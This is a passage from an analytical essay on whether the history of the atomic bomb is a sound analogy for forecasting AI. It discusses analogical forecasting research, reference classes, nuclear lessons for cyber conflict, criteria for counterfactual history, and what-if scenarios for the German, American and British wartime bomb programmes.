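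Having several analogies seems to help, but the reason is unclear. When Green and Armstrong combined all of an expert's analogies, for instance by choosing the most common outcome, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. Using only the closest analogy worked better. Several analogies may help by giving the expert a choice, or people who can think of several may understand the conflict better. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign experts to the two methods and could not control how many cases each expert knew. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues improved the forecasts.

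In 22 cases, the experts predicted something other than what their own analogies implied. They were right in 25% of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%.

These results come from only eight conflicts, and the best figure, 60%, comes from just 23 forecasts. They are encouraging for comparisons about how people behave in a dispute, such as whether rivals will accept a treaty, but they don't cover whether a technology will work. They also give little support for comparing AI with the bomb alone. Experts with a single analogy were right 38% of the time, against 34% for those who tried the method and couldn't think of any, and almost nobody alive has direct experience of the Manhattan Project.

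Green and Armstrong give an example of the danger of stopping at the first analogy. The US environmental regulator approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. People who expect AI to be stable because nuclear deterrence has prevented a third world war face the same difficulty, since deterrence could still fail.

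### The reference class problem

Instead of reasoning from a single case, forecasters can ask how often something happens in a group of similar cases, which they call a reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team designing a school course in Israel. The members predicted that preparing a proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how comparable teams had done. As Green and Armstrong retell it, the colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the project.

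Kahneman's colleague had an obvious group of cases to draw on, but AI fits into too many groups. It can be classed with poison gas, aircraft and the bomb as a technology with important military uses, with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, or with cheap fusion power as a technology that experts confidently expected to transform the world. Extreme outcomes are far more common in some of these classes than in others, and forecasters can't calculate which class to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. A narrower class contains cases that are more like AI, but fewer of them, until only the bomb is left and there is no frequency to calculate.

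Choosing the bomb as a comparison also introduces a selection effect, because people remember it for its extreme consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 100 new technologies had extreme effects, and people remember all five but only one in ten of the rest. They would remember about 15 technologies, a third of them extreme, although the true rate is one in 20. Someone who bases a forecast on only the most famous of the 15 has assumed an extreme outcome before looking at AI. This is true however abrupt the change in explosive power turns out to have been.

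Defenders of the comparison can answer that people chose the bomb because they already had reasons to think AI would be extreme. Those reasons, such as what current models can do, may well be good, but then they support the forecast by themselves and the comparison with the bomb adds nothing to it. Critics who compare AI with electricity instead also have a selection problem, because lists of general-purpose technologies include only successes. Their comparison assumes that AI will spread through the economy, and perhaps that it will spread slowly.

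People can also be selective about which part of nuclear history they compare with AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It recommends a comparison with nuclear winter, the uncertain disruption that a nuclear war could spread through the climate and other global systems. This draws attention to gradual social damage, such as disinformation and distrust, and away from a single catastrophic day. Both comparisons are still chosen to fit a prior view of AI.

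The selection effect is less of a problem for conditional questions. Nobody can infer from the bomb how likely AI is to transform the balance of power. But if AI does transform it, the bomb is one of the few cases that show how governments behave when a technology has that effect, and is worth studying because it is extreme.

### An earlier transfer: cyber conflict

Strategists have applied nuclear history to a new technology before, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the American government, set out which lessons he thought would carry over to attacks on computer networks. He acknowledged that a cyber attack, unlike a nuclear one, is cheap and need not destroy anything, and that its victim may not know who is responsible or even that it has happened.

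Most of the lessons Nye kept were therefore general. Governments would have to make strategy with very little experience while the technology kept changing. Deterrence would involve more than the threat of retaliation. Cooperation would come slowly, and rivals should start with threats that third parties pose to all of them, as the superpowers did when they worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nye also thought that cyber strategy was chronologically at the equivalent of 1960 in the nuclear era, but that its ideas were closer to those of 1950.

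By 2017, nuclear weapons were one of many analogies for cyber conflict. *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, edited by George Perkovich and Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, covers 14 analogies, including privateers, drones, economic warfare and the railway timetables of 1914. In his chapter on nuclear weapons, Steven Miller emphasizes how differently societies adapted to the two technologies. Governments kept nuclear technology under close control from the start, whereas businesses and households came to depend on computer networks long before anyone had worked out how to protect them. In another chapter, Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers ask whether cyber commanders might need authority to act without waiting for the president, as some nuclear commanders had in the 1950s.

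Attributing cyberattacks was easier than many people had feared. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures less than a month after the company discovered it. Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

Governments got better at identifying cyber attackers, but deterrence did not improve to match. Russian intelligence, for example, later entered American government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, a breach discovered in 2020. This suggests that uncertainty about the attacker was not the main obstacle to deterrence. The more important difference from nuclear war seems to be that most cyber attacks do too little damage to justify severe retaliation. States may still be holding back from the most destructive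 attacks, though it is hard to say whether fear of retaliation is the cause. In 2018 the American military's Cyber Command adopted a strategy of confronting hostile hackers continuously because it believed that threats alone would not stop them.

Arms control has produced voluntary rules for cyber weapons but no limits on them. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Russians and Americans, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Cyber weapons are harder to inspect than missiles because showing them to an inspector reveals the flaws they exploit, which the other side can then repair. Nye's advice to begin by cooperating against third parties, such as criminals, has worked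 somewhat better. In December 2024 the United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime, although critics fear that governments will use it against dissidents.

Nye's broad lessons have therefore lasted better than the specific Cold War methods of retaliation and verified limits, partly because broad lessons are hard to refute. Almost nothing except a prompt treaty would have disproved the lesson that cooperation will come slowly. The history of attribution is more useful to people comparing AI with the bomb, because critics of the nuclear analogy identified a real difference but overestimated how much depended on it. Governments largely found out who was attacking them, and the attacks continued for another reason.

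## How to judge a counterfactual history of the bomb

Lessons from the bomb don't become easier to judge with time, as Nye's predictions about cyber conflict did, because each lesson is partly a claim about something that never happened. To say that secrecy mattered is to say that events would have gone differently without it, and the same goes for racing, spying or a gifted manager.

According to Ord, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi, who led the American work on reactors, not to publish his measurements of graphite, one of two materials that could serve in an early reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, relying instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy held the Germans back only if they would have found their mistake had Fermi published. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement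 in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed it. A paper by Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize, might have attracted more attention. Still, the case that secrecy held the Germans back is a good deal weaker than it first looks.

Researchers with only a few cases usually have to test a supposed cause by imagining a case without it. James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* observes that they do this routinely, although nobody is clear about the method's standing. A counterfactual history applies the method at length, giving a reasoned account of what would have followed if one past event, its point of divergence, had gone differently.

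### Six criteria

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996, reissued in 2020), the political scientists Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones:

1. Say exactly what changes and what follows from it. "If Fermi had published his graphite measurements" is clear, and "if the Americans had been less secretive" is not.
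2. Make the assumptions that connect the change to its result consistent with one another and with the change itself.
3. Alter as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Use assumptions that fit well-established theory.
5. Use assumptions that fit well-established statistics.
6. Work out what else would be true if the assumptions were right, and check it against the real record.

Violations of the second criterion are easy to miss. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because somebody would have invented the motor car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early ought to predict railways too. The Counterfactual History Review's *What If the Jews Really Defeated Hitler?* (2013) quotes Benjamin Ginsberg's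 claim that Germany might have got the bomb if Nazism had not driven out the country's best scientists. This claim has a similar problem, because a Germany that kept its Jewish physicists would hardly have been Nazi Germany and might not have started the war.

Virmajoki (2020) argues in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* that people can take this criterion too far. If a car hits a wall at 100 km/h, we can sensibly say that nobody would have been hurt at 40 km/h without explaining why the driver would have slowed down. On this view, Ginsberg's claim is a fair way to ask how much the lost scientists mattered, and its only fault is that it doesn't describe a Germany that could have existed. Lebow (2000) makes the same distinction between "miracle" and "plausible" worlds in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*. People who want to know what a government could have done differently need a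 plausible world.

The criteria about theory and statistics are of limited help, because scholars disagree about which theories are well established. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could supply its own favourite counterfactuals. For example, Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Someone who thinks mistrust causes arms races will expect his plan to have worked, while someone who thinks great powers compete whatever they tell each other will not. No statistics exist on how states respond to such an offer.

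### Two versions of August 1945

Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear weapons, suggests in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* that a longer pause after Hiroshima might have made the attack on Nagasaki unnecessary. This counterfactual does well on most of the criteria. It requires only one small change to the record. The American order of 25 July set no date for the second bomb. Planners first chose 11 August, then moved the attack forward to 9 August because they expected bad weather, so a different forecast would have been enough to delay it. The rest of the record can stay the same. Soviet troops invaded Manchuria shortly after midnight on 9 August, hours before the Nagasaki bomb, and would have shocked Tokyo in any case. The counterfactual also rests on a modest assumption, that leaders need time to take in what has happened to them. Three days barely allowed the Japanese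 command to confirm that the weapon was atomic.

Statistics don't help, because no other government has had to decide whether to surrender after an atomic attack. But the sixth criterion is of some use. If the second bomb made little difference, then Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion should have been the main reasons Japan surrendered, and Wellerstein reports that the invasion may have mattered to Japan's leaders at least as much as the bombs. But Japan kept asking about the emperor's future even after both bombs, which prolonged the war by a week, so a longer pause might only have prolonged the argument. Wellerstein says he isn't confident in any of his alternatives, which seems right. Whether or not his counterfactual is true, it is a good one because the evidence bears on it.

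In *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, the political scientist Andrew Latham imagines a world in which America never used the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise President Truman against it in February 1945. Truman agrees, and promises that the emperor can keep his throne. Japan surrenders in July. The Soviet Union attacks anyway and occupies northern Japan, which invades southern Japan in 1950.

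Several of the story's details contradict the record or one another. Roosevelt was president until April 1945. American claims to possess a super-weapon help to persuade the Japanese by 12 July, four days before anyone had tested one. Japan signs its surrender on 5 August, ten days before the emperor announces it. Correcting these errors would still leave a story that depends on a long chain of events. If it needs six steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The story is then more likely wrong than right, even though each step is probable.

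Latham's counterfactual begins much better than it ends. In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and War Department planners wanted to add a sentence allowing the Japanese to keep their emperor. Asking how the Japanese government would have responded to that sentence is about as reasonable as asking about a delay. Latham wants to show how hard the moral choice was, and he didn't need the civil war to do that.

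### Richard Evans's objection

Many historians distrust counterfactual history. In *Altered Pasts* (2013), the historian of Germany Richard Evans argues that counterfactuals are of little real use in the serious study of the past. Historians work by rules of evidence, and events that didn't happen leave no evidence to apply them to. He also complains that counterfactual writers give individual politicians the power to overturn massive historical forces, and that they skip too many links in the chain of events once they get far from the first change. Prospect's *Altered Pasts by Richard J Evans (Little, Brown, £20.99)* also reports his view that such histories usually tell us more about their authors' beliefs than about the past. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Evans (2014) recalls asking the archduke's grandson what would have happened if the archduke had survived 1914. The grandson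 thought there would have been no First World War and the Habsburg monarchy would not have fallen.

The legal scholar Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, replies that historians explain events as well as recording them, and that calling something a cause means saying what would have happened without it. Evans does this himself. He calls the growing violence of the Nazi stormtroopers the "key factor" in Hitler's rise, and suggests that more skilful manoeuvring by General Schleicher might have put an army man in charge of Germany instead. Evans answers that historians usually say "probably", but this only makes their counterfactuals more cautious.

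The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The philosopher Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, agrees with Evans that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work. Nolan holds that a counterfactual claim is true when it holds in every feasible version of what might have followed. If John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill Abraham Lincoln in April 1865, Lincoln would have been president that June. But there is no fact about who would then have been president in 1990, because equally good versions of the story have different presidents. Evans accepts that historians legitimately use short-term counterfactuals to weigh decisions, according to The Irish Times' *Pouring water on the flames of ‘what if’ history*. Most of what people want to learn from the wartime bomb projects concerns a few years at most, so Evans's objection applies mainly to claims about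 the Cold War and after.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had become inevitable, and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when they answered the second question. Similarly, someone who asks only how the Manhattan Project might have failed will probably conclude that it nearly did.

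### Required steps and alternative steps

Evans says that historians like to list so many causes that an event would have happened even if one of them had been missing. Whether that is true of the bomb depends on how its causes fitted together. Ord diagrams such relationships by drawing each prerequisite as a box. Every box in a vertical set is required, while any one box in a horizontal set is enough.

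The bomb required the basic concepts, a major political commitment and the development work. Both fission and the chain reaction were necessary concepts. The development work could lead to either a uranium or a plutonium bomb, each with its own requirements and alternatives. Ord also grades the steps by difficulty, from those that almost any major power could manage within a year to those that took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

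So a counterfactual that removes political commitment stops the project until somebody restores it, whereas one that removes the plutonium bomb only closes one of two routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route had a 50% chance of success. The project fails only if both fail, so

chance of a bomb = 1 − (chance that the first route fails) × (chance that the second fails if the first has).

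If a bomb project has two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. But the routes may fail for the same reason. If the second is 80% likely to fail when the first does, the chance drops to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If the second always fails when the first does, the chance is 50%, and the second route adds nothing. Steps that both routes require lower the chance further. If the project also needs political commitment, which is 60% likely, even two independent routes give only a 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, chance of success.

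The two American routes were partly independent, since they used different materials and met different technical obstacles. But both needed uranium ore, money from the same government, and first-rate scientists, who were in short supply. The managers also linked them deliberately by putting more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, yet the Americans used the two bombs three days apart. The diagram leaves out such connections and the order in which the steps had to come.

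### Five programmes

The five major powers that Ord compares all tried to develop a bomb during the war. He calls this something of a natural experiment, one in which circumstances rather than a researcher created the different conditions. The table is based on his account.

| Programme | Political commitment | A mistake or shortage | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small from 1939, very large from 1942 | Spent two years on an idea for a uranium bomb that would not have worked | British research, scientists in exile |
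| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Measured graphite wrongly | Scientists in exile, American correction on graphite |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Measured graphite wrongly | Captured the heavy water plant in Norway |
| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Thought that reactors needed enriched uranium | Spies in Britain and America |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Had too little uranium | Little or none known |

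Comparing the five programmes is useful mainly because some errors recurred, and when several good teams make the same mistake, something about the problem itself probably makes that mistake likely. The British and the Germans both got graphite wrong, perhaps because their samples were impure, while the Americans and the Soviets got it right. A historian who studied only the German programme might have blamed this error on Nazi science, but competent teams could evidently reach either result, and a team that had ruled graphite out had little reason to test it again. The Germans also seem to have shared the Americans' mistaken idea of a uranium bomb, and they spent most of the war on inefficient reactor layouts, as the Soviets did at first. American, British and Soviet teams all abandoned the centrifuge, which small groups made to work soon after the war using existing engineering.

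But the five programmes affected one another, so they were not independent trials. British scientists told the Americans what was wrong with the American idea for the bomb. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so the Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two exiles from Hitler's Europe, wrote the memorandum that started the British programme, so Britain benefited directly from scientists Germany had lost. In Norway, the Allies were actively causing the German programme to fail.

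The programmes also differed in too many ways at once. The United States had the most money and the most scientists, and its factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Because it was the only country to build a bomb during the war, the comparison can't show which of these advantages it could have done without.

### Whether, when and to whom

People who call the bomb inevitable and people who call it a fluke are often answering different questions. The question may be whether anyone would have built it at all, when they would have built it, or which country would have been first and how far ahead of the next.

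The case that somebody would have built the bomb is strong. If five independent programmes each had only a one-in-five chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the work could have continued after the war. The science was also hard to delay. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, an American, Philip Abelson, would have found it within a few weeks. By 1964 five countries had tested a bomb. The last four are weaker evidence, because they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

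The date of the first atomic bomb is much less certain than its eventual invention, and a small change in that date could have had large effects. America planned to invade Japan in early November 1945, three months after the first bombs were ready. If the project had finished a year later, the bomb would still have been built, but the war with Japan might well have ended without it.

AI developers sometimes defend their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. They may be right that the technology would be built anyway, but one developer's restraint could still affect when it arrives and who has it first.

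### Einstein, Briggs and Oliphant

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) asks what would have happened to the bomb if Albert Einstein had never been born. He calls the question rather silly, because removing so influential a man would also change the rest of the century. He makes it manageable by considering Einstein's physics separately from his letter to Roosevelt.

The equation *E* = *mc*² matters less to the history of the bomb than its fame suggests. It shows that a little mass is equivalent to a great deal of energy, but not how to release that energy. Scientists discovered fission through experiments on radioactivity, a separate and older line of work, and physicists can calculate the energy of fission without relativity, from the electrical repulsion between the two fragments.

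Historians disagree more about the letter. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* describes it as the start of a slow chain reaction that led to the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. Wellerstein accepts that it began one phase of the work, but doubts that much depended on it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941 the committee he set up after the letter had decided that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely soon, and the push for a real project came from Britain. The two accounts are compatible, because the letter could have started the events that led to the bomb even if other events could have produced it without the letter. Wellerstein adds that the American government encouraged the legend after the war by slipping copies of the letter into its official report on the bomb, since few people would dispute the need for the weapon if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

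The British push did depend on individuals. Lyman Briggs, the committee chairman, had shelved the MAUD report. Mark Oliphant came to America in 1941 to ask why nobody had replied, and got round Briggs by telling Lawrence about the British results. Lawrence took up the cause in Washington, and Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime science, then helped take the work out of the committee's hands. Szilard later said that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Ord lists Bush among those who held the project back and Wellerstein credits him with speeding it up, but both can be right, because Bush changed his mind in 1941.

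If Oliphant had stayed at home, the British would presumably have sent somebody else eventually, since they wanted an answer. So his journey probably didn't decide whether there would be a bomb, but it may have saved some months that later spending might not have made up for. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that America would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British intervention. The case against Briggs depends on a similar guess, that a different chairman would have passed the report on.

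Ord thinks that several people may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more, though he admits that his list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to matter. Someone who wrote an equally good letter to an official who ignored it would not be on the list. The history therefore shows that one person can change the timing of a huge project, but not how often people try and fail.

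## If another country had led, or the work had started earlier or later

It would usually have taken more than one determined visitor like Oliphant to change which country reached the bomb first, when it did so, or how far ahead of the next it was. Germany might have built a bomb, or the Allies might have had one before Germany surrendered. Britain might have gone ahead alone, or nobody might have hurried. The Soviet Union might have had to manage without its spies. Some of these alternatives are much more plausible than others.

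Japan and the Soviet Union never had a serious chance of building the bomb first. By Ord's count, Japan had about 100 researchers working on it, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff as late as 1943.

### A German bomb

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of what Germany could have done. It starts from two real projects that both formally began in mid-1942, the Manhattan Project and Germany's long-range rocket, the V-2. The Manhattan Project shows how much money, labour and time a bomb required, and the V-2 shows how much of each Germany would commit to a single new weapon.

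The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, or about $0.8 billion at the 1940 rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. That was 40% as much, but Germany's economy was only about 44% the size of America's, so the two projects took similar shares of their countries' economies. The German uranium project received roughly 10 million marks during the war, a two-hundredth of what the V-2 cost.

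The uranium bomb took about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workforce, and Popp and colleagues consider it completely beyond Germany's reach. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion. Popp and colleagues call this three times the cost of the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it was one and a half times. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was also using close to 1% of American electricity, which would have been about 3% of Germany's. These burdens look crushing for a country under air attack and fighting on several fronts, though perhaps not quite impossible on cost alone. Popp and colleagues also give technical reasons for ruling the uranium bomb out.

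Plutonium was much cheaper. The plants at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, cost about $74 million by the end of 1945. Together they cost the equivalent of 1.16 billion marks, less than 60% of the cost of the V-2. Popp and colleagues take the V-2's workforce as an upper limit on labour. It included some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, a third of whom died. Hanford's construction camp held 45,000 people in July 1944, so a government prepared to use forced labour on that scale again could have found enough labourers, if not enough skilled engineers.

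Time was the tightest limit on a German bomb. To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs by the Normandy landings in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Americans took three years from their project's formal start to produce four bombs, after about three years of research. A well-run programme could have shortened the research, since Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum on the bomb in a few days. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany had to begin by about mid-1940. Physicists only realized that summer that plutonium might work, so Germany would have had to choose the plutonium route almost immediately. It would then have had about four years for work that took the Allies more than five, from the memorandum to the Trinity test.

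Several other things would have had to change in that same summer:

- **The war.** Germany had just defeated France, and nobody in authority thought it needed a new kind of weapon.
- **The army.** General Karl Becker, a trained chemist who had brought the uranium work under the army, killed himself in April 1940 after a scandal over ammunition supplies. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no ties to science and left the project as it was.
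- **The equipment.** Before anyone had a reactor, only a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, could make enough plutonium to study. Germany had none working until shortly before the end of the war. It had captured one in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris, but Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, helped block a plan to take the Copenhagen machine to Germany, and a colleague kept the project from using the other.
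- **The theory.** Nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function, so the generals had no basis for a decision. In February 1942 an army report praised plutonium as an explosive in its opening and closing pages, while its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret papers, contained no work on it.

With so many changes needed at once, it is easy to see why Popp and colleagues call success very unlikely, though not totally impossible.

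Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, has a different explanation for why Germany didn't build a bomb. His latest book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), draws on documents from Russian archives and the transcripts of Farm Hall, the English house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. He argues that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "trying" means. The state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had.

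Popp and colleagues reject the second claim. They point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the project, and that Heisenberg found time to write a book on cosmic rays. At Farm Hall he also revealed that he had never tried to calculate how much material a bomb would need. This is better evidence than the papers, which could also fit Walker's account, because physicists with very little uranium would have had time for other research.

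The dispute affects how easily history could have gone differently. If Walker is right, Germany had willing scientists and lacked only a decision from above, whereas if Popp and colleagues are right, an order to build the bomb would have gone to people who had not yet asked how one worked. Yet they agree that the Germans were well able to find out, and that Frisch and Peierls needed only days to do so. Their not having asked therefore doesn't seem much of an obstacle once someone gave the order. It is harder to explain why anyone would have given it in the summer of 1940.

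Cameron Reed, who co-wrote the article, had reviewed Walker's book a year earlier. In that review, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) wrote that the Germans came "nowhere close" to a weapon and blamed the programme's spectacular failure on causes including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. The 2026 article says there was no failure, because nobody ever started a bomb programme. The facts hardly changed between the review and the article, so much of the disagreement seems to be about wording.

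Ord judges that a German bomb was a serious threat even with hindsight. Germany made a political commitment earlier than the United States, and he says it spent more on the V-2 than America spent on the Manhattan Project. By Popp and colleagues' figures, the V-2 cost less than half as much in dollars, though the figures do support Ord's broader point that Germany could have afforded a large project. Ord also notes that in April 1942 a German experiment indicated that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, three months before the Americans got that far. The German physicists never used the result to ask for more money, and by the 2026 timetable it was about two years too late.

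Ord thinks a shortage of exceptional scientists may have made the bomb impractical for Germany. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel prizes left soon after Hitler came to power. Ord's view is closer to the 2026 estimate than it sounds, because a very unlikely event can still be a serious threat. If Hitler had even a one-in-twenty chance of getting atomic bombs, most people would have called that serious.

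One weakness of the 2026 timetable is that it takes its deadline from the war as it actually went. If the Normandy landings had failed, Germany might have had another year or more, and a start in 1941 might have been early enough. But that scenario requires changing the war as well as the programme, so a German bomb becomes somewhat more plausible but still unlikely.

### The MAUD report acted on at once

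An earlier American bomb would have required a smaller change. Ord says that Briggs held the MAUD report back from his scientists for five months. If he had passed it on in July 1941, and the whole American schedule had run five months earlier as a result, the Trinity test would have taken place in February 1945 and the first bombs would have been ready in early March. Germany surrendered on 8 May, 90 days before Hiroshima, so any gain of more than about three months would have given the United States a usable bomb while Germany was still fighting.

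The Americans had considered German targets. According to Melber (2023), in *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*, a first, tentative discussion in 1943 named Berlin and Mannheim-Ludwigshafen. When planners chose targets in earnest in April 1945, they could see that the war in Europe was ending and considered only Japanese cities. Melber wrote for an exhibition on turning points in German history, which asked what would have happened if Germany had not surrendered in May, about three months before the first atomic bombing.

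Without Briggs's five-month delay, the bomb would probably not have been ready a full five months earlier than it was in 1945. Oliphant had given some American scientists the main British results before the delay ended. Ord also dates America's major commitment from September 1942, fourteen months after the report, so the delay accounts for little more than a third of that wait. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941.

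Earlier disclosures had not created much urgency either. British scientists told Enrico Fermi about the Frisch–Peierls calculation, but he remained sceptical about a weapon and kept working on reactors. The report's figures might even have misled a government that acted on them at once. It estimated that a plant producing ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. The low estimate would have made the project easier to approve, but the government would very probably have planned it on far too small a scale.

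So a prompt reading of the report might have saved two or three months, perhaps more. The bomb would have had to be ready at least about three months earlier to matter for Germany, and by March 1945 Allied armies were already crossing the Rhine. An American bomb before the German surrender is only a reasonable possibility.

### A British bomb

Britain understood the bomb best in 1941, and for a few months it seemed that it might lead. Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) examines why it didn't. In a review for the London Review of Books, the historian of science Steven Shapin recounts that Churchill approved the making of nuclear weapons on 30 August 1941, before any other leader. Britain's project was the largest in the world until 1942. James Chadwick, a physicist on the MAUD committee, consulted two industrial firms and estimated that Britain could have a bomb in two and a half years,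 which would have meant early 1944.

Others at the time thought Chadwick optimistic, and the later history of the cost estimates suggests they were right. In a letter to the paper, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein called the idea of a wartime British bomb "nonsense". He added that Britain could build one after the war because people like Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, by then knew how. Britain needed seven years of peace and the experience of scientists who had worked in America to test a bomb in 1952, so it is very hard to believe that it could have built one in 1944, under bombardment and without that experience.

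Shapin begins his review with an imaginary history in which Britain builds the bomb first. The Americans never start, Canada helps, and Churchill drops the weapon on Berlin on 1 July 1947. The bomb has taken so much money and material that an invasion of France fails in 1946, and after the war Britain ruins itself trying to remain a great power. The story is weak as a forecast because it depends on Fermi settling in Britain and on Moscow falling in September 1941, and British physicists could hardly have caused Moscow's fall. But it is right that whatever a government spends on a bomb it can't spend on anything else. The historian David Edgerton reckons that the United States could have built about three thousand B-29 bombers for the price of its bombs.

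Farmelo's more serious alternative is that Britain might have joined the American project as an equal. On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that the two countries coordinate their nuclear work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill usually answered Roosevelt at once, but this time he took two months and then replied vaguely. His scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, did not want Britain to be at America's mercy, and Chadwick was confident that Britain would stay ahead. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, the United States committed itself to the bomb, and British observers who had been unimpressed with the American work soon found that it was far ahead of Britain's. Farmelo thinks a quick and friendly answer would probably have made Britain one of two nuclear powers at the end of the war.

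One letter is a small thing to change, but its effect is less certain than Farmelo suggests. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement at Quebec, under which neither country would use the bomb against others without the other's consent. When Roosevelt died, his successor, Truman, said he had never heard of it, and American officials had to get a copy from London. Congress then passed a law that forbade sharing nuclear secrets even with former allies. A partnership made in 1941 might have gone the same way. However, British engineers would have brought more knowledge home. America would still have had the bomb first, but Britain might well have had its own a few years before 1952.

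### No crash programme during the war

The United States could also have treated the bomb as research for after the war, as every other power in effect did, if Roosevelt had decided more cautiously in 1941 or 1942. This scenario requires only a small change to history, since the Manhattan Project was the exception. By Ord's figures, the project took about 0.4% of American national income in its peak year, and its total cost equalled nine days of the country's war spending. The same sum would have been much harder to get from Congress in peacetime. Much of the money was also spent to finish sooner, because the managers pursued several methods at once in case some failed.

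Without that effort, the bomb would have come later, perhaps by a few years or a decade, but nobody has a good way to calculate the delay. It is easier to judge who would have built it.

A new technology usually becomes cheaper to reproduce as knowledge and tools improve. In 1945 only the richest country could build the bomb in three years, and only by spending lavishly. Ten years later several countries might have done so on an ordinary defence budget. If so, had the bomb been delayed, no country would have been its only owner for long, and several might have built it at about the same time.

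Later weapons give this argument some support. Four years separated the first American and Soviet atomic bombs, but the two countries' first hydrogen bomb tests came about a year apart, in 1952 and 1953, though the Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until 1955. In Ord's table their intercontinental missiles are also a year apart, in 1959 and 1960. Both governments were already spending heavily on these weapons, so neither had to wait for the other to prove that they worked. The Independent's review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* adds that American restraint would not have stopped Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb.

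Only the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. Britain tested one in 1957, and China and France followed about ten years later. If several countries had developed it at once, that would probably have meant two, or three at most.

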